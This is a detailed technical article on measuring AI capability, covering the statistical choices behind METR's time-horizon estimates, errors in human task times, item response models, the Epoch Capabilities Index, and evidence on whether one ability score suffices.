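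For videos, METR also tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relation between length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. According to METR, this is because questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

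A job's price is also a poor measure of its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what the jobs paid. Kwa had expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours and, in a January 2026 note for METR, still could not explain the result.

Video length and price are only stand-ins for human time, however. A person watching a video can skip ahead, and METR could find no data on how long people take to answer such questions. These failures are evidence against the stand-ins, and human time itself might have done better.

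### Labour-market tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had more than 40 AI systems attempt text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each job reported how long its tasks take and rated the AI systems' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success.

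Across some 60,000 ratings, success barely depended on human time. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data from 2025, analyzed by the same method. The table puts these results and METR's own slopes on one scale and shows how each would change a success rate of 60%.

| | Change in log-odds for ten times the human time | Success rate falls from 60% to |
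|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, average agent | −2.0 | 17% |
| METR's suite, all agents pooled | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's cut-off for a usable relation | −0.83 | 40% |
| Labour-market tasks, all | −0.27 | 53% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | −0.29 | 53% |
| Healthcare practitioners | −0.06 | 59% |

The pooled figure for METR's data is smaller than the average for single agents, as we would expect when one curve is fitted to agents of very different ability. Mertens and colleagues also fitted each AI system separately, and few of these curves were steeper than their pooled one. The two datasets therefore differ even more for single systems than the pooled figures of −0.27 and −1.08 suggest. By METR's rule, labour-market tasks would not have a meaningful time horizon.

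Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite contains very short tasks that O*NET lacks, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. The reported times would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. Random errors in the ratings also flatten the curve, but they would have to reverse about three verdicts in eight to cut a slope to a quarter of its value near a success rate of 50%.

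They think the most promising explanation is that the tasks are of different kinds. METR's are mostly software problems with a definite right answer, while office work often has many acceptable answers. But subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs, −0.29, is almost the same as the slope for all jobs.

The format of the tasks may matter more. Each task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the AI systems had to answer in at most 700 words. In a real job, much of a long task may consist of finding that information, working through files and talking to colleagues. If the prompt removes most of that work, a task that takes a person a week may leave the AI system with little more to do than one that takes an hour. But the word limit probably hurt the answers to long tasks most, which would have made the curve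 steeper.

Slopes also differed between occupations. They were significantly negative in 11 of the 22 job groups, and the steepest was −0.39, in personal care and service. In the other 11, including legal work and healthcare support, human time had no detectable relation to success.

A slope this shallow makes horizons grow misleadingly fast. Mertens and colleagues found that the horizons of leading AI systems on these tasks doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while the systems' failure rates took more than two years to halve. Near a success rate of 50%, a gain of two percentage points doubles the horizon when the slope is −0.27, compared with about 15 points at METR's average slope. They therefore prefer to track the success rate at a fixed task length.

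METR had the same problem when it compared domains. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate a slope, so METR assumed its usual 0.6. When it tried this assumption on LiveCodeBench, where it knew the true slope was much higher, the horizons appeared to grow faster than they really did. Its horizons for OSWorld, a test of computer use through screenshots, depend on the same assumption. They were about a fiftieth of those for software and reasoning. A moderate error in the slope would not eliminate so large a gap, but the growth rate of the OSWorld horizons is less certain.

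Difficulty can be meaningful even when it is only weakly related to human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that an item response model can still describe such tasks well, with a single difficulty for each task. However, the model cannot express an agent's ability as a length of time.

### Tasks longer than those in the suite

None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Difficulty rises with human time in a nearly straight line from 30 minutes to the end of the suite, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue it. They sketch a hypothetical curve whose slope changes after one day. If difficulty levelled off there, as it does between two and 30 minutes, a small improvement in agents would make horizons rise sharply. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would seem to stall while agents kept improving. METR's formula would not reveal either change,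 because it assumes a straight line.

One reason to expect a change is that long projects involve different work. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Kwa's note for METR gives the example of an agent with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace either a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone for three years. The suite cannot distinguish these cases, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

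The mix of checkable work and judgement may also change with task length. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less time than many of the programming tasks that the same systems complete. If the long tasks in a suite require more judgement than the short ones, difficulty could rise steeply with human time because the kind of work changes. A suite of long programming tasks would then produce a different curve.

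Estimating the curve at these lengths also requires knowing how long the tasks take people. METR already relies on estimated times for most of its longest tasks, and timing several professionals on a month-long project would cost far more. An item response model could still rank such tasks by difficulty from the agents' results, but it could not convert the ranking into hours without reliable human times.

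## Choices in fitting the curve: slope, shape, weights and noisy times

In March 2026, METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, the longest of any AI system at the time. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the runs turned out, but not for uncertainty about how to fit the curve.

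Barry's analysis for METR that month tested the method by refitting the same data with 11 other curves and several other changes. He used Opus 4.6 as his main example because its horizon was closest to the end of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least, so the analyst's choices matter most. His figures describe METR's fit as of March 2026. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has its own appendices on estimating difficulty, timing people and diagnosing time horizons.

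### One slope per agent or one for all

METR estimates a separate slope for each agent, and a few failures on very easy tasks can change that slope a lot. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8, so its predicted success rate on one-minute tasks is 99.5%. In logistic regression, a run's effect on the slope depends on the gap between its result and the predicted success rate, multiplied by the task's distance from the horizon on the logarithmic scale. For a failure at a one-minute task, the gap is almost 1 and the distance is ln 720, about 6.6. A success at a 24-hour task also flattens the curve, but its gap is 0.64 and its distance is only ln 2, about 0.69. The failure flattens the curve about 15 times as strongly.

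A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's 50% horizon, so the data fix the curve at a point somewhere above 50% success, and the curve pivots around that point. The flatter curve is higher for tasks longer than this point, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, but it is lower for shorter tasks, so it reaches 80% at a shorter length.

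Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other agent's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because none was as close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Dropping all the SWAA tasks, which take at most 30 seconds, changed horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that affect the horizons are probably on tasks of one to 15 minutes.

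A mistake in METR's own code made the slopes even flatter. Until 3 March 2026, the fit maximised the likelihood minus a penalty on the square of each agent's slope. Such penalties, called regularization, are used to stop estimates from becoming extreme. This one pulled every slope towards zero, where human time has no effect on success. It raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones, for which most tasks lie beyond the horizon and the pivot is below 50%. It generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. The penalty is still in the code, but its weight is too small to matter in practice.

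Pulling each slope towards the average slope is easier to justify. An agent's slope depends on a few surprising results, while the average draws on thousands of runs by many agents. When Barry tried this, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as he pulled the slopes closer to the average, so he gave every agent the same slope.

To test the curves, he took each agent and task family in turn, refitted the curve without that agent's results on that family, and then predicted those results. The shared slope did best on both squared error and log-likelihood. Differences in slope between agents may be real, but the data measure them too poorly for separate slopes to improve predictions.

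Barry's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 when each agent has its own slope, and about 0.84 when all agents share one. Using the shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 hours and raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96 minutes. The two curves cross at tasks of about three and a half hours, where both predict 68% success.

When all agents share a slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every agent, about 5.2 at a slope of 0.84, so the 80% horizon adds no information to the 50% horizon. Testing whether one agent is steadier than another on short tasks requires separate slopes or a different measure.

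With the slope fixed, the only part of an agent's results that affects h is the weighted number of successes, as in the Rasch model. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, assumed a slope of 0.7 for every AI system and calculated horizons from overall accuracy and task lengths, ignoring the individual results. This recovered METR's upward trend, and the post suggests that horizons may add little to plain accuracy. They do add little to the ranking of agents that attempt the same tasks, but the number of minutes also depends on the human times.

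Giving each task its own slope, as the two-parameter model does, would help with faulty short tasks. If strong agents fail a task as often as weak agents do, the model can fit a shallow slope to it, so those failures have little effect on the agents' estimated abilities. Barry left this option for later because it requires fitting all agents together. His comparison on held-out families therefore shows that one shared slope did better than one slope per agent, but it did not test one slope per task.

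### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, so a failure on an easy task strongly influences the fit. To reduce this influence, Barry capped the predicted success rate by multiplying it by 0.995, which gives an agent at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task. He based this figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. The cap lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 11.2 hours and raises its 80% horizon to about 77 minutes. In another version, he combined the cap with the beta-binomial model and set the correlation between runs to 0.1 instead of estimating it.

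A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly:

p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

Here x is β(ln h − ln t), the log-odds in the logistic model. At x = 6.9, the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success and the Cauchy curve 95%. A failure there is more likely under the Cauchy curve, so it flattens the fitted curve less.

The analyst can also keep the logistic curve and change how the fit penalizes errors. Under maximum likelihood, the loss for a failure is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Under least squares, the loss is p², which never exceeds 1. Moving the prediction from 95% to 99.9% raises the loss for a failure from 3.0 to 6.9 under maximum likelihood, but only from 0.90 to 1.00 under least squares. Barry also fitted both the logistic and the Cauchy curve by least squares.

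The Weibull curve, which Hamilton and Ord read as evidence about hazards, gives Opus 4.6 horizons of about 11.2 hours and 68 minutes, close to those from the standard fit.

Other methods assume no formula for the curve. A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Local regression, or LOESS, fits a straight line around each length, using the nearest half of the data and giving the closest tasks the most weight. Both methods allow the predicted success rate to rise with task length, which isotonic regression and monotone splines do not.

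These methods are less precise because they use little information from distant tasks. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, one reader described computing horizons by local regression. The trend stayed much the same, but the intervals were somewhat wider. The logistic formula gives narrower intervals because it lets results on far shorter or longer tasks help locate the 50% point. If the formula is wrong, part of that extra precision is false.

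The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods Barry considered reasonable, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The horizons of most other agents varied less. The alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 35% compared with the standard fit.

Scores on the held-out families do little to distinguish the shapes. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve scored about the same, and all scored worse than the logistic curve with a shared slope. The scores average over tasks of every length, and most tasks are far shorter than the horizon of Opus 4.6. A curve can therefore score well overall and still be wrong about the few long tasks on which that horizon depends. Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope logistic curve with a spline that all agents share.

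### Averaging over tasks or over families

Weighting every task equally estimates how well an agent would do on a random task from the suite, while weighting every task family equally estimates how well it would do on a task from a randomly chosen family. The two weightings can rank agents differently when families vary in size.

Suppose a suite has 20 one-hour tasks. Sixteen are crosswords, which form one family, and each of the other four is its own family. Agent C is better at crosswords and agent D is better at everything else.

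| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the 16 crosswords | 75% | 50% |
| Success rate on the 4 other tasks | 25% | 75% |
| Average, all tasks equal | 65% | 55% |
| Average, all families equal | 35% | 70% |
| Average with METR's weights | 50% | 63% |

METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so the 16 crossword tasks have a total weight of 16/√16 = 4, the same as the other four tasks together. In this example, METR's weights put agent D ahead, as equal family weights would, but by a smaller margin. If both agents have a slope of 0.8, agent C's 50% horizon is 2 hours 10 minutes with equal task weights, one hour with METR's weights and 28 minutes with equal family weights.

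All of these answers are valid. A company that makes crosswords should weight every task equally, because its work resembles the suite. Someone who sees the suite as a sample of many kinds of work should weight families equally, since the number of crosswords reflects how easy it was to write more of them. But equal family weights let a single odd task count as much as a family of 20. The square root is a compromise between representing many kinds of work and using all the available data, though it has no similar interpretation.

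The choice of weights matters far less in METR's data than in the example. In Barry's analysis, removing the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%. Large and small families must therefore yield similar horizons for most agents, though this could change when METR adds or removes tasks.

### Few tasks near the horizon

Weighting cannot make up for missing tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that the best agents' horizons crossed during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, even though METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The curve passed below the 95% intervals of the observed success rates for tasks of 30 to 60 minutes and of one to two hours.

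Most of the six tasks came from cybersecurity contests. The post speculates that Anthropic held back on such skills because they are dangerous. If so, the 59 minutes partly reflects a decision about one subject. Even if that guess is wrong, the curve cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of subject when most of the tasks in a range of lengths concern one subject. The task descriptions are also public, so a developer could train on similar tasks, with or without METR's chart in mind, and succeeding on one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

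The same problem arose on longer tasks as agents improved. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the newer suite with human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five it never solved were too few to rule out a much longer horizon, which helps explain why the interval around its estimated horizon extended to 66 hours.

One of Barry's checks shows how much a few long tasks can change an agent's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changed most agents' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

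Nearly all of this fall came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had success rates below 100% on four of its problems, at 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. On the same four, Opus 4.6 reached 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most RE-Bench problems involve making something faster or better, and Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at such work elsewhere. Barry therefore treats the scores as legitimate.

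If so, 12 hours is a fair result for a suite that includes these optimisation problems, and seven hours is fair for one that doesn't. Barry considers this kind of uncertainty larger than any from the curve. METR's bootstrap already includes it, and the intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

### Errors in human times

The standard fit also treats every human time as exact. Barry estimated the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings where METR had both. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging the times of n people divides the variance of the error by n.

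The classical model of measurement error treats the recorded time as the true time multiplied by independent noise. Under this model, the longest recorded times are usually too long and the shortest too short, because a task is more likely to land at one extreme if its error pushed it in that direction. Recorded times are therefore more spread out than true ones, which flattens the curve.

A made-up suite shows the size of the effect. The natural logarithms of its true task times, in minutes, follow a normal distribution with a mean of ln 60 and a standard deviation of 2. Each recorded time has the error of an expert estimate, with a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same logarithmic scale. On average, a task's true distance from one hour on that scale is then 4/(4 + 1.05²), or 0.78, of its recorded distance. A task recorded at 16 hours therefore typically takes about 8.8 hours.

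An agent with a true 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.8 would seem to have a horizon of about 14 hours in this suite, because tasks recorded at 14 hours typically take eight. Its fitted slope would drop to about 0.57. Its 80% horizon would change much less, from 85 minutes to about 76, because the flatter curve offsets the increase in the 50% horizon. An agent with a true 50% horizon of 15 minutes, which is below the middle of the suite, would instead seem to have a shorter horizon of about ten minutes.

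Barry expected the same pattern in METR's data, with 50% horizons too long for the strongest agents and 80% horizons too short in general. His simplest check was to lower every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. This cut recent agents' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Lowering the times would shorten horizons even if the original times were accurate, and some agents still had horizons above eight hours. Wild overestimates for the longest tasks therefore do not explain the long horizons. However, the cap cannot correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

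### Correcting the errors by simulation

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. This is the idea of simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. Barry multiplied the recorded times by random noise with λ times the variance of the errors already present, created 200 such data sets for each value of λ and refitted the horizons. He then fitted the curve

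h(λ) = h(0) × e^(cλ)

Here h(0) is the ordinary estimate and c measures how fast the horizon grows with added noise. Setting λ to −1 removes the variance from the original errors, so the corrected horizon is h(0) × e^(−c). For example, if doubling the error variance raises a horizon by 56%, the correction divides the ordinary estimate by 1.56, a cut of 36%.

That is the size of the correction for the standard fit of Opus 4.6. The next table shows the results for several curves. The uncorrected values are calculated from the corrected ones and the percentage changes that Barry reports.

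| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% cap | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 77 min | 85 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 68 min | 74 min |
| LOESS | – | – | 67 min | 83 min |

LOESS has no corrected 50% horizon because some of its curves never fell to 50% once Barry had added noise.

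The correction narrows the range of 50% horizons from 8.4 to 12 hours down to 6.8 to 7.9 hours, so much of the apparent disagreement between the curves may come from how differently they respond to errors in human times. The shared-slope result barely changes. It depends least on an uncertain correction, which is another reason to prefer the shared slope.

Without the public tasks, the corrected 50% horizons are between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Two reasonable decisions together cut the headline figure of 12 hours by more than half, to about the lower limit of its published interval.

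The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 stayed the same in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. The true correction could therefore be anywhere from zero to a 60% cut. For agents before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

### Errors that SIMEX should leave alone

SIMEX also requires that the recorded times scatter around the true time. In the Berkson model, the true times scatter around the recorded time instead. For instance, METR rates every RE-Bench problem at eight hours. If some take five hours and others 13, and eight is right on average, the error is of the Berkson type. An expert who gives all tasks of the same kind a single best-guess time would also produce Berkson errors.

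Under Berkson error, very long recorded times are not overestimates on average. The scatter still flattens the curve somewhat, which makes 80% horizons too short, but it is no reason to lower the 50% horizon. SIMEX lowers it anyway, because the noise the analyst adds is classical. That noise raises the horizon whatever the type of the original errors, and SIMEX extrapolates the trend back to zero noise.

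In the made-up suite, an analyst who estimates a horizon of 14 hours and then applies SIMEX gets eight hours. That correction is right if the errors in the recorded times are classical. If they are Berkson errors, the original 14 hours was correct, and SIMEX has wrongly removed more than 40% of the horizon.

Zhao raised this objection while estimating how hazards change within tasks. In a simple simulation with errors as large as Barry found, SIMEX over-corrected that estimate by 5.5% for single timings and 9.9% for expert estimates. These percentages do not apply to horizons. Zhao also points out that one cannot distinguish the two kinds of error from the rise in the SIMEX curve.

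Tasks with both an expert estimate and later timings could help show which kind of error applies. Under Berkson error, tasks that experts put at eight hours would take people eight hours on average, while under classical error they would take less. The comparison would have to allow for selection, because METR only has valid timings for tasks that somebody finished. METR's errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds. An average of several people's times looks more like the classical case, and a rough expert estimate looks more like the Berkson case. Most of the longest tasks have only estimates, so Barry's correction of the 50% horizon is more likely to be too large than too small for the strongest agents.

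Errors can also push all the times in the same direction, and neither model accounts for this. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, so leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as SIMEX lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

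ErnestScribbler also included the random uncertainty in human times when calculating the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all the human times would matter much more. If METR's testers were all faster, or all slower, than the skilled person the horizon is supposed to describe, and the gap were as large as the typical difference between individual testers, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

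## One ability score or several

An item response model that learns difficulty from the agents' own results avoids the errors in human completion times, but it gives each agent an ability score instead of a time horizon in minutes. Using a single score assumes that one number can describe how well an agent does on every kind of task. The score takes more work to compute than an average success rate, and it often ranks the agents in the same order.

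### When the total score is enough

Suppose every agent makes n runs at every task. Let θ be one agent's ability, b_j the difficulty of task j, and c_j the number of times the agent succeeds at that task. Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of the agent's results is, apart from a constant,

θC − Σ c_j b_j − n Σ ln(1 + e^(θ − b_j))

Here C is the agent's total number of successes, and both sums run over the tasks. The separate results c_j appear only in the middle term, which does not contain θ, so the estimate of θ depends on the results only through C. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

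C = n Σ σ(θ − b_j)

The right-hand side is the total the model predicts for an agent of ability θ. It rises with θ, so the agent with more successes always gets the higher ability estimate. Statisticians call C a sufficient statistic.

Under the Rasch model, solving a hard task earns no more credit than solving an easy one. If two agents have the same total and one solved more of the hard tasks, it must also have failed more of the easy ones, and the extra successes and failures cancel exactly in its ability estimate. This follows from the formula used to fit the model, so it holds even for data that violate the model. A Rasch ranking that matches the ranking by average success is therefore not evidence that agents have a single ability.

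In *CWE-bench*, for example, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) made 250 tasks by planting security flaws in real open-source programs. They asked 11 agents to find and repair the flaws without telling the agents what the flaws were or where to look. Each agent attempted every task four times. The abilities estimated by a Rasch model rank the agents in the same order as their average success rates.

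The fit does put agents and tasks on a common scale. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts success rates of 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. It places 66 tasks (bootstrap interval 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent, so that agent is predicted to fail them more often than not. For the 20 tasks that no agent solved, the results set only a lower limit on difficulty, because much harder tasks would have produced the same failures.

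A single ability score leaves out part of what the same data show. Under the Rasch model, a more able agent has a better chance at every task, so, luck aside, it should succeed on all four attempts at more tasks and fail all four at fewer.

| Agent | Average success rate | Solved four times | Solved one to three times | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
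| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than Opus 5.5, but the number of tasks it solved on every attempt is higher by six. The number it failed on every attempt is also higher by two than for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose average is 6.6 points lower. Luck could explain both gaps, but it is less likely to explain why two agents of nearly equal ability had mixed results on 66 and 44 tasks. A separate slope or run correlation for each agent could describe this difference, but one ability per agent cannot.

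### When agents attempt different tasks

The average misleads when agents attempt different tasks. Suppose half of a suite's tasks have difficulty −1 and the other half difficulty 1. Agent E attempts only the easy half and succeeds 70% of the time, while agent F attempts only the hard half and succeeds 50% of the time. Agent E has the higher average, but its ability is −1 + ln(0.7/0.3), or about −0.15, and agent F's is 1. On the whole suite, the Rasch model predicts 47% success for E and 69% for F.

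This calculation works only if other agents attempted both halves. Without them, we could add any constant to the difficulty of the hard half and to the abilities of the agents that attempted it, and every prediction would stay the same. The comparison between E and F would be arbitrary.

The two-parameter model replaces the total C with a weighted total, Σ a_j c_j, where a_j is the slope of task j. An agent that solves one task with a slope of 2 then outranks an agent that solves three tasks with slopes of 0.5. In practice, the weighting changes little when everyone takes the same test. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that ability and total score typically correlate above 0.9 even when slopes vary.

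Item response models can also make tests shorter. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, were enough to score a system. This cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

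Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most AI systems have taken only a minority of the benchmarks, so a plain average would compare results from different exams. The index uses the formula of the two-parameter model, but treats each benchmark as a single item:

s = σ(a(θ − b))

Here s is a system's score on the whole benchmark, between 0 and 1. Epoch estimates an ability θ for each of about 200 systems, and a difficulty b and a slope a for each of about 50 benchmarks. Other parameters account for lucky guesses and for faulty questions that keep scores below 100%.

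As in the Rasch model, the zero of this scale is a convention. The unit is also a convention, because multiplying every θ and b by a positive constant and dividing every slope by it changes no prediction. Lewis points out that GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an early convention and 150 under the present one. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 therefore does not mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

The gap in ability between two systems also depends on the choice of the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of ability, and raising it from 88% to 98% takes 1.9. With a straight line, both gains would take the same increase in ability. The paper behind the index compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor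 problem because another curve would change individual gaps but not the broad trend.

Treating a whole benchmark as one item loses more information. The index cannot distinguish a system that answers the easiest half of the questions from one that answers a different half, and it does not estimate how hard any single question is. It is also not tied to human effort, so a score of 166 does not indicate which jobs a system can do. Epoch now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which does not give it a natural unit either. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems.

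### Tying difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE* keeps the individual tasks and relates their difficulty to human time at the end. It first fits a two-parameter model to pass-or-fail results on METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks, covering software repair, machine learning, office work and cybersecurity. The table of results is 51% full. Then, using only METR's tasks, it fits a straight line relating the logarithm of human time to the estimated difficulty.

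On this line, each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which difficulty equals its ability, so a gain of 0.85 units of ability doubles the horizon. The analysis uses the best AI system from each two-month period and finds that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months METR reported in 2025.

This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although *BRIDGE* presents it as independent. The paper estimates abilities from more benchmarks than METR's, but it converts those abilities to minutes using METR's tasks and human times, so an error in those times would affect both results.

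The line fits METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81, which leaves a lot of scatter. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, predictions of human time from task difficulty would typically be off by a factor of about four. A straight line also misses the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

For benchmarks without human timings, the method assumes that a task as hard for agents as METR's one-hour tasks also takes people about an hour. The labour-market study by Mertens and colleagues casts doubt on this assumption, because success there hardly depended on human time. GDPval, one of the four added benchmarks, consists of work from 44 occupations. A predicted time of one hour for a GDPval task may mean only that the task is as hard for agents as METR's one-hour tasks, not that a professional would need an hour.

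*BRIDGE* also discards the variation between repeated runs, because it counts a task as solved if an agent succeeds in at least half of them. Agent A from the second section, which always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, would score 50%. Agent B has an even chance at every task, so with eight runs per task it would reach at least four successes on 64% of tasks. The rule makes B look more capable than A, although both succeed in half of their runs.

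METR also has a measure called MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix of the November 2026 update to its modelling method.

### Evidence for more than one ability

If a single ability were enough, two systems with the same score would do about equally well on every kind of task. Epoch's results for separate subjects do not fit this pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering benchmarks, 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra's score for mathematics is 170.

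Larger gaps can appear outside the benchmarks. Epoch also tests AI systems on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer systems differed by 17 points, although they were roughly tied on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. None of the six systems in the comparison met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

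The gap suggests that this work depends on skills that the benchmarks in the index hardly measure. Epoch's tasks require systems to gather context and use tools as its staff do. But all the tasks come from one organisation, and a gap between two systems is not enough to determine how many abilities are involved.

Models with several abilities address that question directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared such models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds. With two abilities, there are two simple ways to combine them. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

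p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Here d is the difficulty of the problem. In a noncompensatory model, each ability has to suffice on its own, and the two probabilities multiply:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a system has abilities of 2 and −1 and every difficulty is zero, the compensatory model predicts a success rate of σ(1), or 73%, while the noncompensatory model predicts 0.88 × 0.27, or 24%.

Adding a second compensatory ability hardly improved predictions of unseen answers, but adding a second noncompensatory ability raised the share of correct predictions from 84.7% to 86.1%. Third and fourth abilities added very little, and the noncompensatory model with two abilities scored best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

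One of the two abilities concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other concerns the problem as a whole, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state. Larger size and step-by-step reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. An average over all eight kinds of problem would show steady progress and hide how little the second ability had changed. The study covered 11 fairly small systems, with at most 27 billion parameters, so stronger ones may not show the same split.

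Safety benchmarks also measure several things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explain most of the variation between language models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyzes individual questions to find out which capabilities a benchmark measures.

In large data sets, however, scores in different subjects are strongly correlated. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, studied the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 exam questions in 56 subjects. The correlation between scores in two subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. A system that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, so a single score captures much of the difference between strong and weak systems.

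Such correlations are high partly because the systems vary so widely, from one billion to 238 billion parameters. Closely matched systems can still differ a lot. If scores follow a normal distribution and two systems tie in one subject, a correlation of 0.92 still leaves a typical gap in another subject of more than half a standard deviation of the whole group. A single ability score can therefore separate generations of AI systems well but still be a poor guide to choosing between the two best.

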